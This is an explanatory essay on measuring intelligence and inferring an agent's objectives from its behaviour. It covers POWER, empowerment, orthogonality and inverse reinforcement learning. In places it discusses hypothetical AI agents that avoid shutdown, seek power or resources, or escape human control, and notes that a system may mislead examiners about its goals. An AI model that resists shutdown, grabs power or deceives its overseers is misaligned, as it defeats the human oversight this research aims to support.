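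Even with both inputs settled, the number of bits may not match what people mean by intelligence. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although most people would think this task harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program immediately, and that it would be the harder one for a mind trying sequences at random. He regards human "impressiveness" as a more complicated notion built on optimisation.

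Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far less likely outcomes than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky also distinguished intelligence from the power to bring about unlikely outcomes. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, and the password helps only where money helps. But the examiner must then decide how much each domain counts, as with universal intelligence.

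### Convergent instrumental goals

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposes, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are useful as means to almost any final goal. An agent can therefore count as intelligent even if bad luck sometimes stops it from achieving them. Gathering energy is one such goal, and Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, who developed the idea of convergent instrumental goals, also list self-preservation and self-improvement. Taylor's definition avoids a mistake that examiners could easily make, which is to call a paperclip maximiser stupid because it makes few staples. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would behave alike for a long time, both gathering energy, perhaps eventually from stars, and would differ mainly in what they finally built.

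To apply the definition, an examiner needs a list of instrumental goals and a record of how far the system achieves them, but doesn't need to know the system's final goal. The list, however, then serves as an objective. If system A gathers more energy and system B gathers more knowledge, their ranking depends on the relative value of energy and knowledge, which depends on what an agent will use them for. An agent that builds dams would value them differently from one that proves theorems, and the phrase "almost any final goal" does not specify how much weight to give each kind of agent.

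The ranking also depends on when the agents are tested. Energy is useful because an agent can spend it, but a paperclip maximiser that has just turned its last reserves into paperclips would rank below a hoarder that never uses any energy, even if the hoarder cannot turn energy into anything else. The definition is poorly suited to tasks that end after one step. A system that answers a single mathematics question has no time to gather resources, and Taylor accepts that accuracy would be the natural measure there.

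### Keeping options open

A more mathematical approach is to measure the options an agent still has. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. This is roughly how much its choices can affect what it will see. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of eight distinguishable rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a robot locked in one room has none. Causal entropic forces are a related idea from physics, in which a system moves as if pushed towards states that keep the widest variety of future paths open over some period.

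Neither measure mentions a goal, but both need a time horizon, and the choice of horizon can matter a lot. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a small environment where an agent's empowerment over n steps differs between odd and even values of n and never converges as n grows. Empowerment also depends on the sensors. If the robot's camera can distinguish a thousand shades of carpet, the robot has many more options by this measure in a carpet shop than in a hospital. The designer has to decide that the differences between carpets don't matter in order to exclude them.

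Turner and colleagues propose a measure called POWER, which brings objectives in openly. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and define

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

- R is a reward function, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution D.
- V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent could expect to collect from state s onwards, if it followed the best policy for R.
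- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Rewards one step later count γ times as much.
- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step.

For example, suppose an agent can be in one of three states: in a workshop, in a library, or shut down for good. From either room, it can stay or walk to the other, but it cannot shut itself down. Let D assign each state a reward chosen independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in the workshop can go to whichever room has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the agent's POWER is 2/3. With three rooms, it would be 3/4. This agrees with the ordinary idea that more options mean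 more power.

But suppose D contains only one reward function, which gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for anything else. The shut-down state then has a POWER of 1 and the workshop has 0, which reverses the ranking even though the rooms and doors are the same.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and prove a result that limits it. Any reward distribution has variants that differ only in which states get which rewards. If one state offers all the options of another and more, in a sense they make precise, it has at least as much POWER as the other in at least half of these variants. In the example, the three variants put the single reward of 1 in the workshop, the library or the shut-down state. The workshop has more POWER than the shut-down state in the first two variants and less in the third.

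That vote gives every variant the same weight. Turner and colleagues point out that some variants may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If they treat the two rooms as one state called "running", there are only two variants and the vote is tied.

The action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one for most goals. In another of their environments, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north-east is the best move for two thirds of the reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a state that is extremely useful for a few goals can score higher than a state that is better for most goals.

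POWER has a more basic problem as a definition of superintelligence, because it measures an agent's position and assumes the agent will make perfect use of it. Some choice of lottery ticket would make a person rich, but someone who doesn't know which ticket to choose has little power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually find. In their example, an agent has five possible destinations, two of which are almost impossible to discover by trial and error. If rewards again vary evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that can find three of the destinations scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6.

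This version is much closer to a measure of ability. To calculate it, however, an examiner must give the agent one reward function after another and average the results. Universal intelligence uses the same procedure, but here there is a single known environment and the examiner chooses the distribution over reward functions.

### Counting independent outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves rewards out altogether. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system S as

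I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length in bits of a complete description of the system and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly. A system "knows" a domain if N grows without limit as the domain grows while C stays fixed, so that the density goes to infinity.

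Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 divided by 700, or about 0.01. Larger tables have lower densities, because their length grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries. Adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits turns the small table from a list of stored answers into a program that can multiply numbers of any length. For numbers with n digits, the program's density is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.8 for 100 digits and 8 for 1,000.

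This distinction is useful and does not depend on anyone wanting the products. Choi also makes the stronger claim that the measure captures the capacity for achieving goals "without requiring goals to be specified". One way to test this claim is to change the multiplication program so that it adds 1 to every answer. The new program is only a few bits longer and its outputs are just as varied, so it has practically the same density, yet every answer is wrong. Choi accepts this and describes such a system as a powerful generaliser with poor calibration. Choi also concedes that a source of true randomness technically meets the criterion for knowing, but adds that correctness shows whether a system's capacity is directed at a domain.

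The standard of correctness has to come from outside the formula. In arithmetic, it comes from the domain itself. For creative work and questions of taste, Choi says it depends on the evaluators, who may disagree. Even the number of independent outputs depends in practice on who is counting. Choi gives the example of "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog", which a compression program treats as nearly the same phrase and a poet may treat as two different ones. In theory an ideal observer could settle the count, but nobody can compute its answer. Both N and C also vary with the domain, so comparing a chess engine with a translator also requires weights.

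Another problem with the measure as a guide to superintelligence is that it favours short programs. Choi's table of examples lists the multiplication program, a chess engine, a language model and the human brain as all knowing their domains, with a density that goes to infinity. At any fixed size their densities differ. Choi puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so a person who multiplies flawlessly has a far lower density than the 800-bit program. Choi attributes this to the brain's breadth, but a superintelligence is supposed to be broad. He also treats universal intelligence as a complement to his measure, because it covers the ability to acquire new skills in new environments, and using it reintroduces the rewards and the weights.

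### Three difficult agents

An agent that wants to stop existing may need great skill if its operators have guards and backup copies. Optimisation power measures this skill. If the agent would have survived in 1,023 of 1,024 default outcomes, succeeding scores 10 bits, while an agent that starts beside an unguarded switch may score 1 bit. By Taylor's definition, the guarded agent would seem most intelligent just before it succeeds, when it has gathered the resources to defeat its guards, and would then lose everything the definition counts. Taylor accepts that an agent trying to die as fast as possible will usually score badly. Choi's density doesn't depend on what the agent wants, because it measures what a system can produce, regardless of how the system uses it.

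An agent can also score low on such a measure merely because it is impatient. Suppose it can have 10 paperclips now, or spend a year building a factory and then have 100. If it values a paperclip next year at a twentieth of one today, the factory is worth only 5 to it, so taking the 10 is the best choice by its own ranking. Taylor's definition still counts it as less intelligent than a patient agent, because it has built nothing. She adds that extreme patience can look foolish too, as when an agent puts its resources into improbable schemes to avert the heat death of the universe. With POWER, the examiner decides how much patience to assume by setting γ.

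The third agent is capable but has a very modest goal. A reader of Yudkowsky's post described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power repeated checks that the coin is gone. Since the coin had about an even chance of landing tails anyway, all this scores about 1 bit. The same machine would score very highly under Taylor's definition because it captured the star's energy. If it had simply put the coin in a drawer and stopped, both scores would be low, though its abilities might be just as great.

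The second version of POWER handles all three agents better than the other measures, because it depends on what each agent would do if it had other goals. Calculating it again requires a way to change an agent's goal without changing its abilities.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It is the usual reason for thinking a superintelligence would not automatically be kind. Whether the thesis is true depends partly on how one measures intelligence.

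Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis using a measure of intelligence based on how well an agent achieves its own goals across varied situations. He says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex. For the remaining goals, he argues that AIXI works with any reward signal, so a highly capable agent with any such goal is at least possible in theory. He also argues that denying the thesis for real-world agents with some goal G would mean that even a society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not build an efficient machine that pursues G.

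The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what can exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes it from the much stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motives, which readers may naturally take it to mean. Armstrong's argument does not support the stronger claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already contains values. If that is right, it affects which combinations of intelligence and motives evolution tends to produce, but it does not show that any combination is impossible.

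Taylor suggests that some goals lead to more capable behaviour than others. She imagines agents that permanently believe in Newton's physics. Some of them want arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers. By building what they want, they gain computing power that their rivals never think of seeking. In a less contrived version, agents that like to build varied and interesting things are more likely to stumble on new physics. A defender of orthogonality can reply that all these agents began with the same skills and that a curious goal merely gave some of them more to learn from. With this reply, the defender keeps orthogonality as a claim about which agents can exist but concedes that goals can affect how capable an agent becomes.

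Taylor also doubts that a goal is always a separate part that can be replaced. An agent might, for example, give each state a value and always move to the most valuable state within reach. From the start it can go left, which it values at 3, or right, which it values at 5. The start must then have a value of 5, the value of the best state it leads to. Changing the value of "left" to 8 gives the agent a new goal, provided that the start also changes to 8. Changing only the start to 9 makes the agent's values inconsistent and may make it behave wastefully. It is clear in this example which numbers are free to vary, but nobody knows the equivalent for a mouse's brain, so it is unclear what it would mean to keep the mouse's intelligence and replace its goals.

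The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise requires general intelligence, which covers every human cognitive ability, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

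Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI risk readily imagine it thinking that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't imagine it thinking that killing all humans is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a machine that exceeds humans in every domain of interest must also exceed them at ethical reasoning, so it should be able to reflect on its goal and reject it.

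Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can consider the ethical thoughts as well as any human can, but whether it accepts them depends on whether they are true, since intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad in itself, and the machine is correct to say so. The machine can also consider changing its goal, but it will judge the change by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser would usually decide against switching to protecting ecosystems, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Häggström gives an exception, in which the maximiser switches for the sake of paperclips because a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser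 changes its goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

Häggström acknowledges that this reply assumes "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goal. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, would dispute that, and he leaves part of the issue unsettled. Even if they are right, a machine could know that an act is wrong and still do it, unless knowing a moral truth is enough to motivate any agent to act on it.

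Müller and Cannon are right that the definitions differ. If superintelligence requires the "general wisdom" in Bostrom's early definition, a machine with terrible aims may not qualify, but that doesn't make it any safer. The argument for risk doesn't need the word "superintelligent" if its proponents can show that a machine might escape human control through skill at planning and acquiring resources, whether or not it is wise. Turner and colleagues offer limited support for this step. They prove that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it best to avoid being shut down, but they caution that this does not prove that real superintelligent systems would seek power.

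## Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour

Yudkowsky's efficiency test and his measure of optimisation power score a system by its own preferences, so an examiner must first find out what those preferences are. Asking the system may not work, because it may be unable to answer or have a reason to mislead. The examiner can instead look for an objective that would explain its behaviour. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1930s, and computer scientists began studying it seriously around 2000.

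### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observable prices and purchases. Earlier theories relied on utility, which nobody can observe directly. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for the same money or less, her choice reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second.

An agent's choices can contradict one another. Suppose apples cost £2 and pears £1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear for £9. One apple and four pears would have cost £6, so she could have bought those and had £3 left for more fruit. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four pears for £9, when four apples and one pear would have cost £6. If she always prefers more fruit, no utility function fits both choices.

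Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that rises with every additional good if and only if it contains no contradictions of this kind. Here, a purchase reveals a basket to be at least as good as any other that would have cost no more at the time, and better than any that would have cost less. A contradiction is a chain of purchases that leads back to its starting point, in which each purchase reveals its basket to be at least as good as the next one and at least one reveals it to be better. When there is no such chain, Afriat's method also constructs a utility function that fits.

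Now suppose the shopper buys one apple and four pears when pears are cheap, and four apples and one pear when apples are cheap. She spends £6 each time, and the other basket would have cost £9, so there is no cycle. With a apples and p pears, her purchases fit the utility function √a + √p, which gives both baskets 3. They fit equally well with the smaller of 2a + p − 6 and a + 2p − 5, which gives 1 to the basket with more apples and 0 to the other. Swapping a and p in this second function produces a third that also fits but ranks the basket with more pears higher. She never had a choice between the two baskets, so her purchases are consistent with her preferring either one or being indifferent. Purchases at many more prices would narrow the candidates.

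Afriat's theorem has to assume that shoppers prefer more goods to fewer. Otherwise, indifference between all baskets of goods would explain any list of purchases, even a contradictory one.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people's choices do not show their reasons for making them. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. Her behaviour is reasonable, but no strict preference about what she eats fits both choices. Someone who saw only the first choice would conclude that she doesn't care for apples.

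A defender of revealed preference can reply that the observer described her options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and her choices are consistent once we separate them. This is a fair account of her reasons. But if an observer may separate options whenever two choices seem to conflict, no choice can contradict another, so any set of choices passes Afriat's test.

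### Objectives that fit anything

If any objective that fits the behaviour is allowed, every system has one. Any policy π is optimal for the objective that assigns 1 to each history in which every action is one that π would take, and 0 to every other history. The same construction made a stone in a field perfectly efficient. If a machine presses a red button, spins round twice and stops, then on this account its objective was to do exactly that.

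The same method would have produced an objective whatever the machine had done, so the fit is no evidence that the machine has one. By contrast, the hypothesis that a program's objective is to win at chess predicts its moves in positions it has not yet played, and a string of blunders would count against the hypothesis.

Afriat's theorem can exclude some behaviour because it allows utility to depend only on the goods in the basket. Every informative inference needs some restriction of this kind on the candidate objectives, and it is the observer who chooses it. (Formal scores of goal-directedness, which grade how well a goal explains what a system does, need one too.)

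### Inverse reinforcement learning

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding a reward function that would explain a given policy, using a description of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for a policy that achieves a high total reward.

One practical reason to infer an objective from behaviour is that some tasks, such as cleaning a table, are easy to demonstrate but hard to write a reward function for. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this field and its older counterpart in economics. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per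 cent.

Economists also infer people's preferences to predict what they will do when circumstances change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little over time, so past sales alone cannot show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred the preferences of Danish car owners and then simulated their behaviour under different taxes. Such predictions depend on finding the right reward function, because one that merely reproduces the old behaviour may not predict behaviour under a new tax.

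Too many reward functions are consistent with the observed behaviour. The simplest gives 0 for everything, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same total. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that any constant reward has this effect. Excluding constants does not help much. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that infinitely many reward functions may still fit a policy in a fixed environment. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This picks a single answer, but the demonstrator's real reward function need not be the one with the widest margin.

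Reward shaping produces many of the other solutions. Choose any number h(s) for each state s, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over what it might be, and γ is the discount factor. Whatever an action gains by leading to a state with a high h, the agent pays back on the step after. Over a whole lifetime the additions come to −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Since this is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies does not change.

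For example, a hospital robot starts at its dock and earns 10 for delivering medicine to a ward. It can call the lift and ride up, which takes two steps, or use a stair-climber, which takes three. With γ = 0.9, the lift is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the stairs 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so it calls the lift. If h is 5 in the lift and 0 everywhere else, calling the lift earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and riding it earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the lift is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. An observer cannot tell from the robot's behaviour whether it is rewarded only for delivering medicine or is also rewarded for calling the lift and penalised for riding in it.

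If the lift breaks down, calling it leaves the robot at the dock, and the two robots behave differently. The robot with the original reward takes the stairs. The other keeps calling the lift and never delivers anything, because it earns 4.5 for each call, which gives a discounted total of 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 if it calls forever.

### Choosing left 80 per cent of the time

So far the observer has assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. Real agents are less regular. Suppose a system faces the same choice many times and picks left 80 per cent of the time. A common assumption is that such a system follows a logistic rule,

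P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the utility of left minus the utility of right, and β is the system's competence. If β is 0, it chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the option it prefers. Rearranging the rule gives

βd = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The data fix the product of competence and strength of preference, and nothing else. All of these systems pick left 80 per cent of the time:

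| Competence (β) | Preference for left (d) | What the system is like |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 0.1 | Reliable, with a weak preference for left |
| 0.139 | 10 | Unreliable, with a strong preference for left |
| −1.39 | −1 | Prefers right, and tends to do the opposite of what it prefers |

The problem persists in tasks with many steps. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule for whole policies, and the reward again affects behaviour only through its product with a competence parameter.

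For some purposes the difference between the reliable and the unreliable system doesn't matter. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so multiplying d by 100 and dividing β by 100 may describe the same system on a different scale. If the system later faces a choice with twice as much at stake, βd doubles to 2.77, and both descriptions predict that it will pick the better option 94 per cent of the time.

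The difference does matter to someone who wants to measure competence. To say which of two systems has the higher β, an examiner needs a common scale for how much each cares, and their choices do not provide one. Setting each system's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0 would assume that both care equally about getting the best instead of the worst, which is part of what the examiner wanted to find out.

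Negative competence is more serious because it reverses the objective. A robot with its motors wired backwards would behave this way, and so would a person who has mixed up the labels on two levers. The percentage alone cannot rule out such cases.

The percentage may not be evidence that the system makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same formula for people who always choose what is best for them but have reasons the observer cannot see. Alice may order pepperoni on only 80 per cent of her visits because she had it for lunch on the other days. On this interpretation, β measures how much the observer is missing, not how competent Alice is.

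In this setting, a superintelligence's objective is harder to infer than an imperfect system's because it would make few mistakes. If a system picks left every time, an observer can tell that it does not prefer right, but not how strongly it prefers left. An imperfect system's errors carry that information. Cao and colleagues note that observers can infer very little about the rewards of an agent that never errs, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes such agents from its results for this reason. An observer can learn more by offering the system gambles, because gambles reveal strength of preference, as they did with Alice's pizzas.

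### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The logistic rule is only one way preferences might lead to action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers what an observer can infer without assuming any particular rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If the person's policy is π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π and the environment completely, so further observation would add nothing.

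Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner, which maps reward functions to policies, could ignore its input and always produce the same policy. An observer who has no view about which planners are likely therefore can't rule out any reward function from a person's behaviour. Whatever a machine acting on the person's behalf does, the person might have a reward function under which the machine falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

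This result is unsurprising because the observer has assumed nothing. The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity as Legg and Hutter did, argue that this remedy fails here.

The argument starts with a lower limit. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover π by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short program. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But some useless pairs come very close to this limit, because a short program can construct each of them from π:

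- The planner always produces π, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The person wants nothing and acts mechanically.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise. The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise. The person hates everything they do and is perfectly irrational.

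A sensible explanation needs more than this. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. To separate what they wanted from their mistake, an explanation has to include the size of the effect and the reason it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The same goes for every other bias. Judgements about which behaviour is irrational also vary between cultures and even from one day to the next, so a particular division into preferences and mistakes involves choices that π does not determine.

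Suppose π takes a million bits to describe, a useless pair takes 100 bits more than π, and the sensible pair takes 10,000 bits more than π. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit then favours the useless pair over the sensible one by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

If the sensible pair, p and R, explains the behaviour, so does the pair made up of the reward −R and a planner that does the reverse of p. Describing this second pair takes only a few extra bits for the two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the person's real objective to its exact opposite.

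Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the useless ones, and they support it with evidence about human psychology rather than a proof. They also concede that one could design a programming language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description of all, a weakness that universal intelligence shares. The mirror-image argument is stronger because it needs only a language in which inserting two minus signs adds little to the length of a description.

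Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently have such assumptions, because they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions with David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, since what a person wants could be a matter of fact even if behaviour alone does not determine it. Their result concerns inference from behaviour and does not show that evidence about the brain would be equally unhelpful.

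### The circle between competence and objective

A father plays ten games of chess against his daughter and loses eight. If he was trying to win, he is the weaker player, but if he wanted her to enjoy the game and keep playing, he may be a very good player who succeeded. We need to know his goal to judge his skill from these games, but we also need to know his skill to infer his goal. For example, leaving a queen undefended is probably deliberate if a grandmaster does it and probably a mistake if a beginner does.

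Defining a system's intelligence by its success at its own goals is circular if those goals are inferred from its behaviour. To avoid the circularity, an observer has to assume something about either the system's competence or its goals that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a level or kind of competence and infers the objective. Anderson and colleagues did the reverse in a study of professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust describe. They assumed that servers want to win, which is hard to doubt, and inferred what the servers believed about where best to aim.

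When an agent's objective is unknown, its successes reveal more about its ability than its failures do. If a player wins a strong chess tournament, then, luck aside, they can play strong chess, whatever their reasons for playing. If they lose, however, they may have been unable or unwilling to win. An examiner can therefore establish that a system has at least a certain ability without knowing its objective, provided the system happens to exercise that ability. This helps to show that a system is superhuman at a given task, but it is much less helpful for showing that a system is not, or for comparing two systems that succeed at different things.

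Inferring objectives from failures is even riskier. Armstrong and Mindermann point out in their criticism of revealed preference that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

### Observing the agent in several environments

The natural next step is to watch the father play other opponents. Cao and colleagues show how much an observer can learn this way when they already know the rule that connects rewards to choices.

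They first describe every reward function that fits a policy in one environment. The agent follows a version of the logistic rule, with a known noise level λ, which plays the part of 1/β. Choose any number v(s) for each state, to stand for how good it is to be there. There is then exactly one reward function that produces both the policy π and those values:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

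Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy gives three independent probabilities for each state, or 30 in total, so ten numbers remain free, one for each v(s). If v is 0 everywhere and λ is 1, the reward for each action in a state is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it there. Rawat and Rust use this as their example of a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly and is generally wrong.

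The free numbers arise because it is hard to tell whether an agent chooses an action for its immediate reward or for the rewards it expects later. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines those rewards up to an added constant, which does not affect the agent's behaviour.

For example, suppose a worker can take job A or job B. Let x be how much more she enjoys A than B, and let y be the value of a promotion that follows a year later if she takes A. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, if she takes A 80 per cent of the time, then x + 0.9y = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. This equation alone can't tell us whether she prefers the job itself or only wants the promotion. Suppose the firm then halves the chance of promotion, and she takes A only 60 per cent of the time. This gives x + 0.45y = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.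 Solving the two equations gives y ≈ 2.2 and x ≈ −0.6, so she enjoys A less than B and takes it for the promotion.

This is an advance on reward shaping, and it shows that unlimited data from one environment can reveal less about preferences than modest data from two. However, inferring the worker's preferences still requires an assumption about how they produce her behaviour. If λ were 2, both answers would double. If she reliably did the opposite of what she preferred, both would change sign, and the reversed preferences would fit the two environments as well as they fitted one. A planner that ignores its reward can likewise produce any pattern of behaviour across any number of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann say that more environments can resolve other ambiguities, but not the one in their result.

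### Which ambiguities are harmless

An observer may not need to recover the whole reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) accept in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions may fit even infinite data, and examine which uses of a reward function this ambiguity affects. For example, an objective that is ambiguous only in its unit and zero point is still definite enough to judge performance.

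Skalse and Abate (2024) do this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the three standard assumptions about behaviour: that the agent is optimal, that it follows the logistic rule, and that it balances reward against keeping its behaviour random. In all three cases, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as people use the inferred reward in the environment where the agent was observed. A machine that takes over the hospital robot's deliveries, with the same lift and stairs, can use either of the robot's possible rewards.

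That guarantee does not extend to a different environment. If the results of actions differ in even one state, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may be as far from the true one as the paper's measure of distance allows. A small change in patience, γ, can have the same effect. Suppose h in the lift is 5,000 instead of 5. Calling the lift then earns 4,500 and riding it earns −4,990, which still comes to 9 when γ is 0.9. If γ rises to 0.91, the total drops to about −41 and the robot takes the stairs, although a robot rewarded only for delivering medicine would still use the lift.

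This makes the reply less reassuring. The people most interested in a superintelligence's objective want to know what it would do in new environments, such as when it has new tools or more power. They can't predict that from an objective that is determinate only for situations already observed.

Skalse and Abate also examine what happens if the observer's assumption about behaviour is wrong. An observer who uses the logistic rule with the wrong positive β still ranks all policies correctly, which confirms that the difference between the first two rows of the table is harmless for ranking policies. If the observer only wants to know which policy is best for the agent, the logistic rule also works for any agent that has some chance of taking every action and takes its best action most often. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is optimal, any error in that assumption can make the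 inference wrong. Under each standard assumption, even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong belief about what actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

### Assumptions about error

The action a person takes most often is not always their best one. Suppose someone passes a bakery every evening and buys a doughnut on four evenings out of five, although she resolves every morning not to. An observer who assumes the logistic rule infers that she prefers to have the doughnut, while one who assumes that people give too much weight to immediate pleasures may infer that she would rather not have it. Watching her for more evenings would not settle which observer is right, because they disagree about how her choices relate to her preferences.

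Psychology gives some reason to prefer the second assumption. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays and may reverse their plans as a temptation approaches. Researchers have built hyperbolic discounting, attitudes to risk and limited planning into inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them. This is the best evidence that the approach can make progress without a perfect theory of human error. The reward remains ambiguous, however, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of this ambiguity to agents that do not discount exponentially.

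Another proposal is to treat apparent irrationality as the sensible use of limited brainpower, suited to the conditions in which humans evolved. This would provide a principled model of error. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the approach is extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

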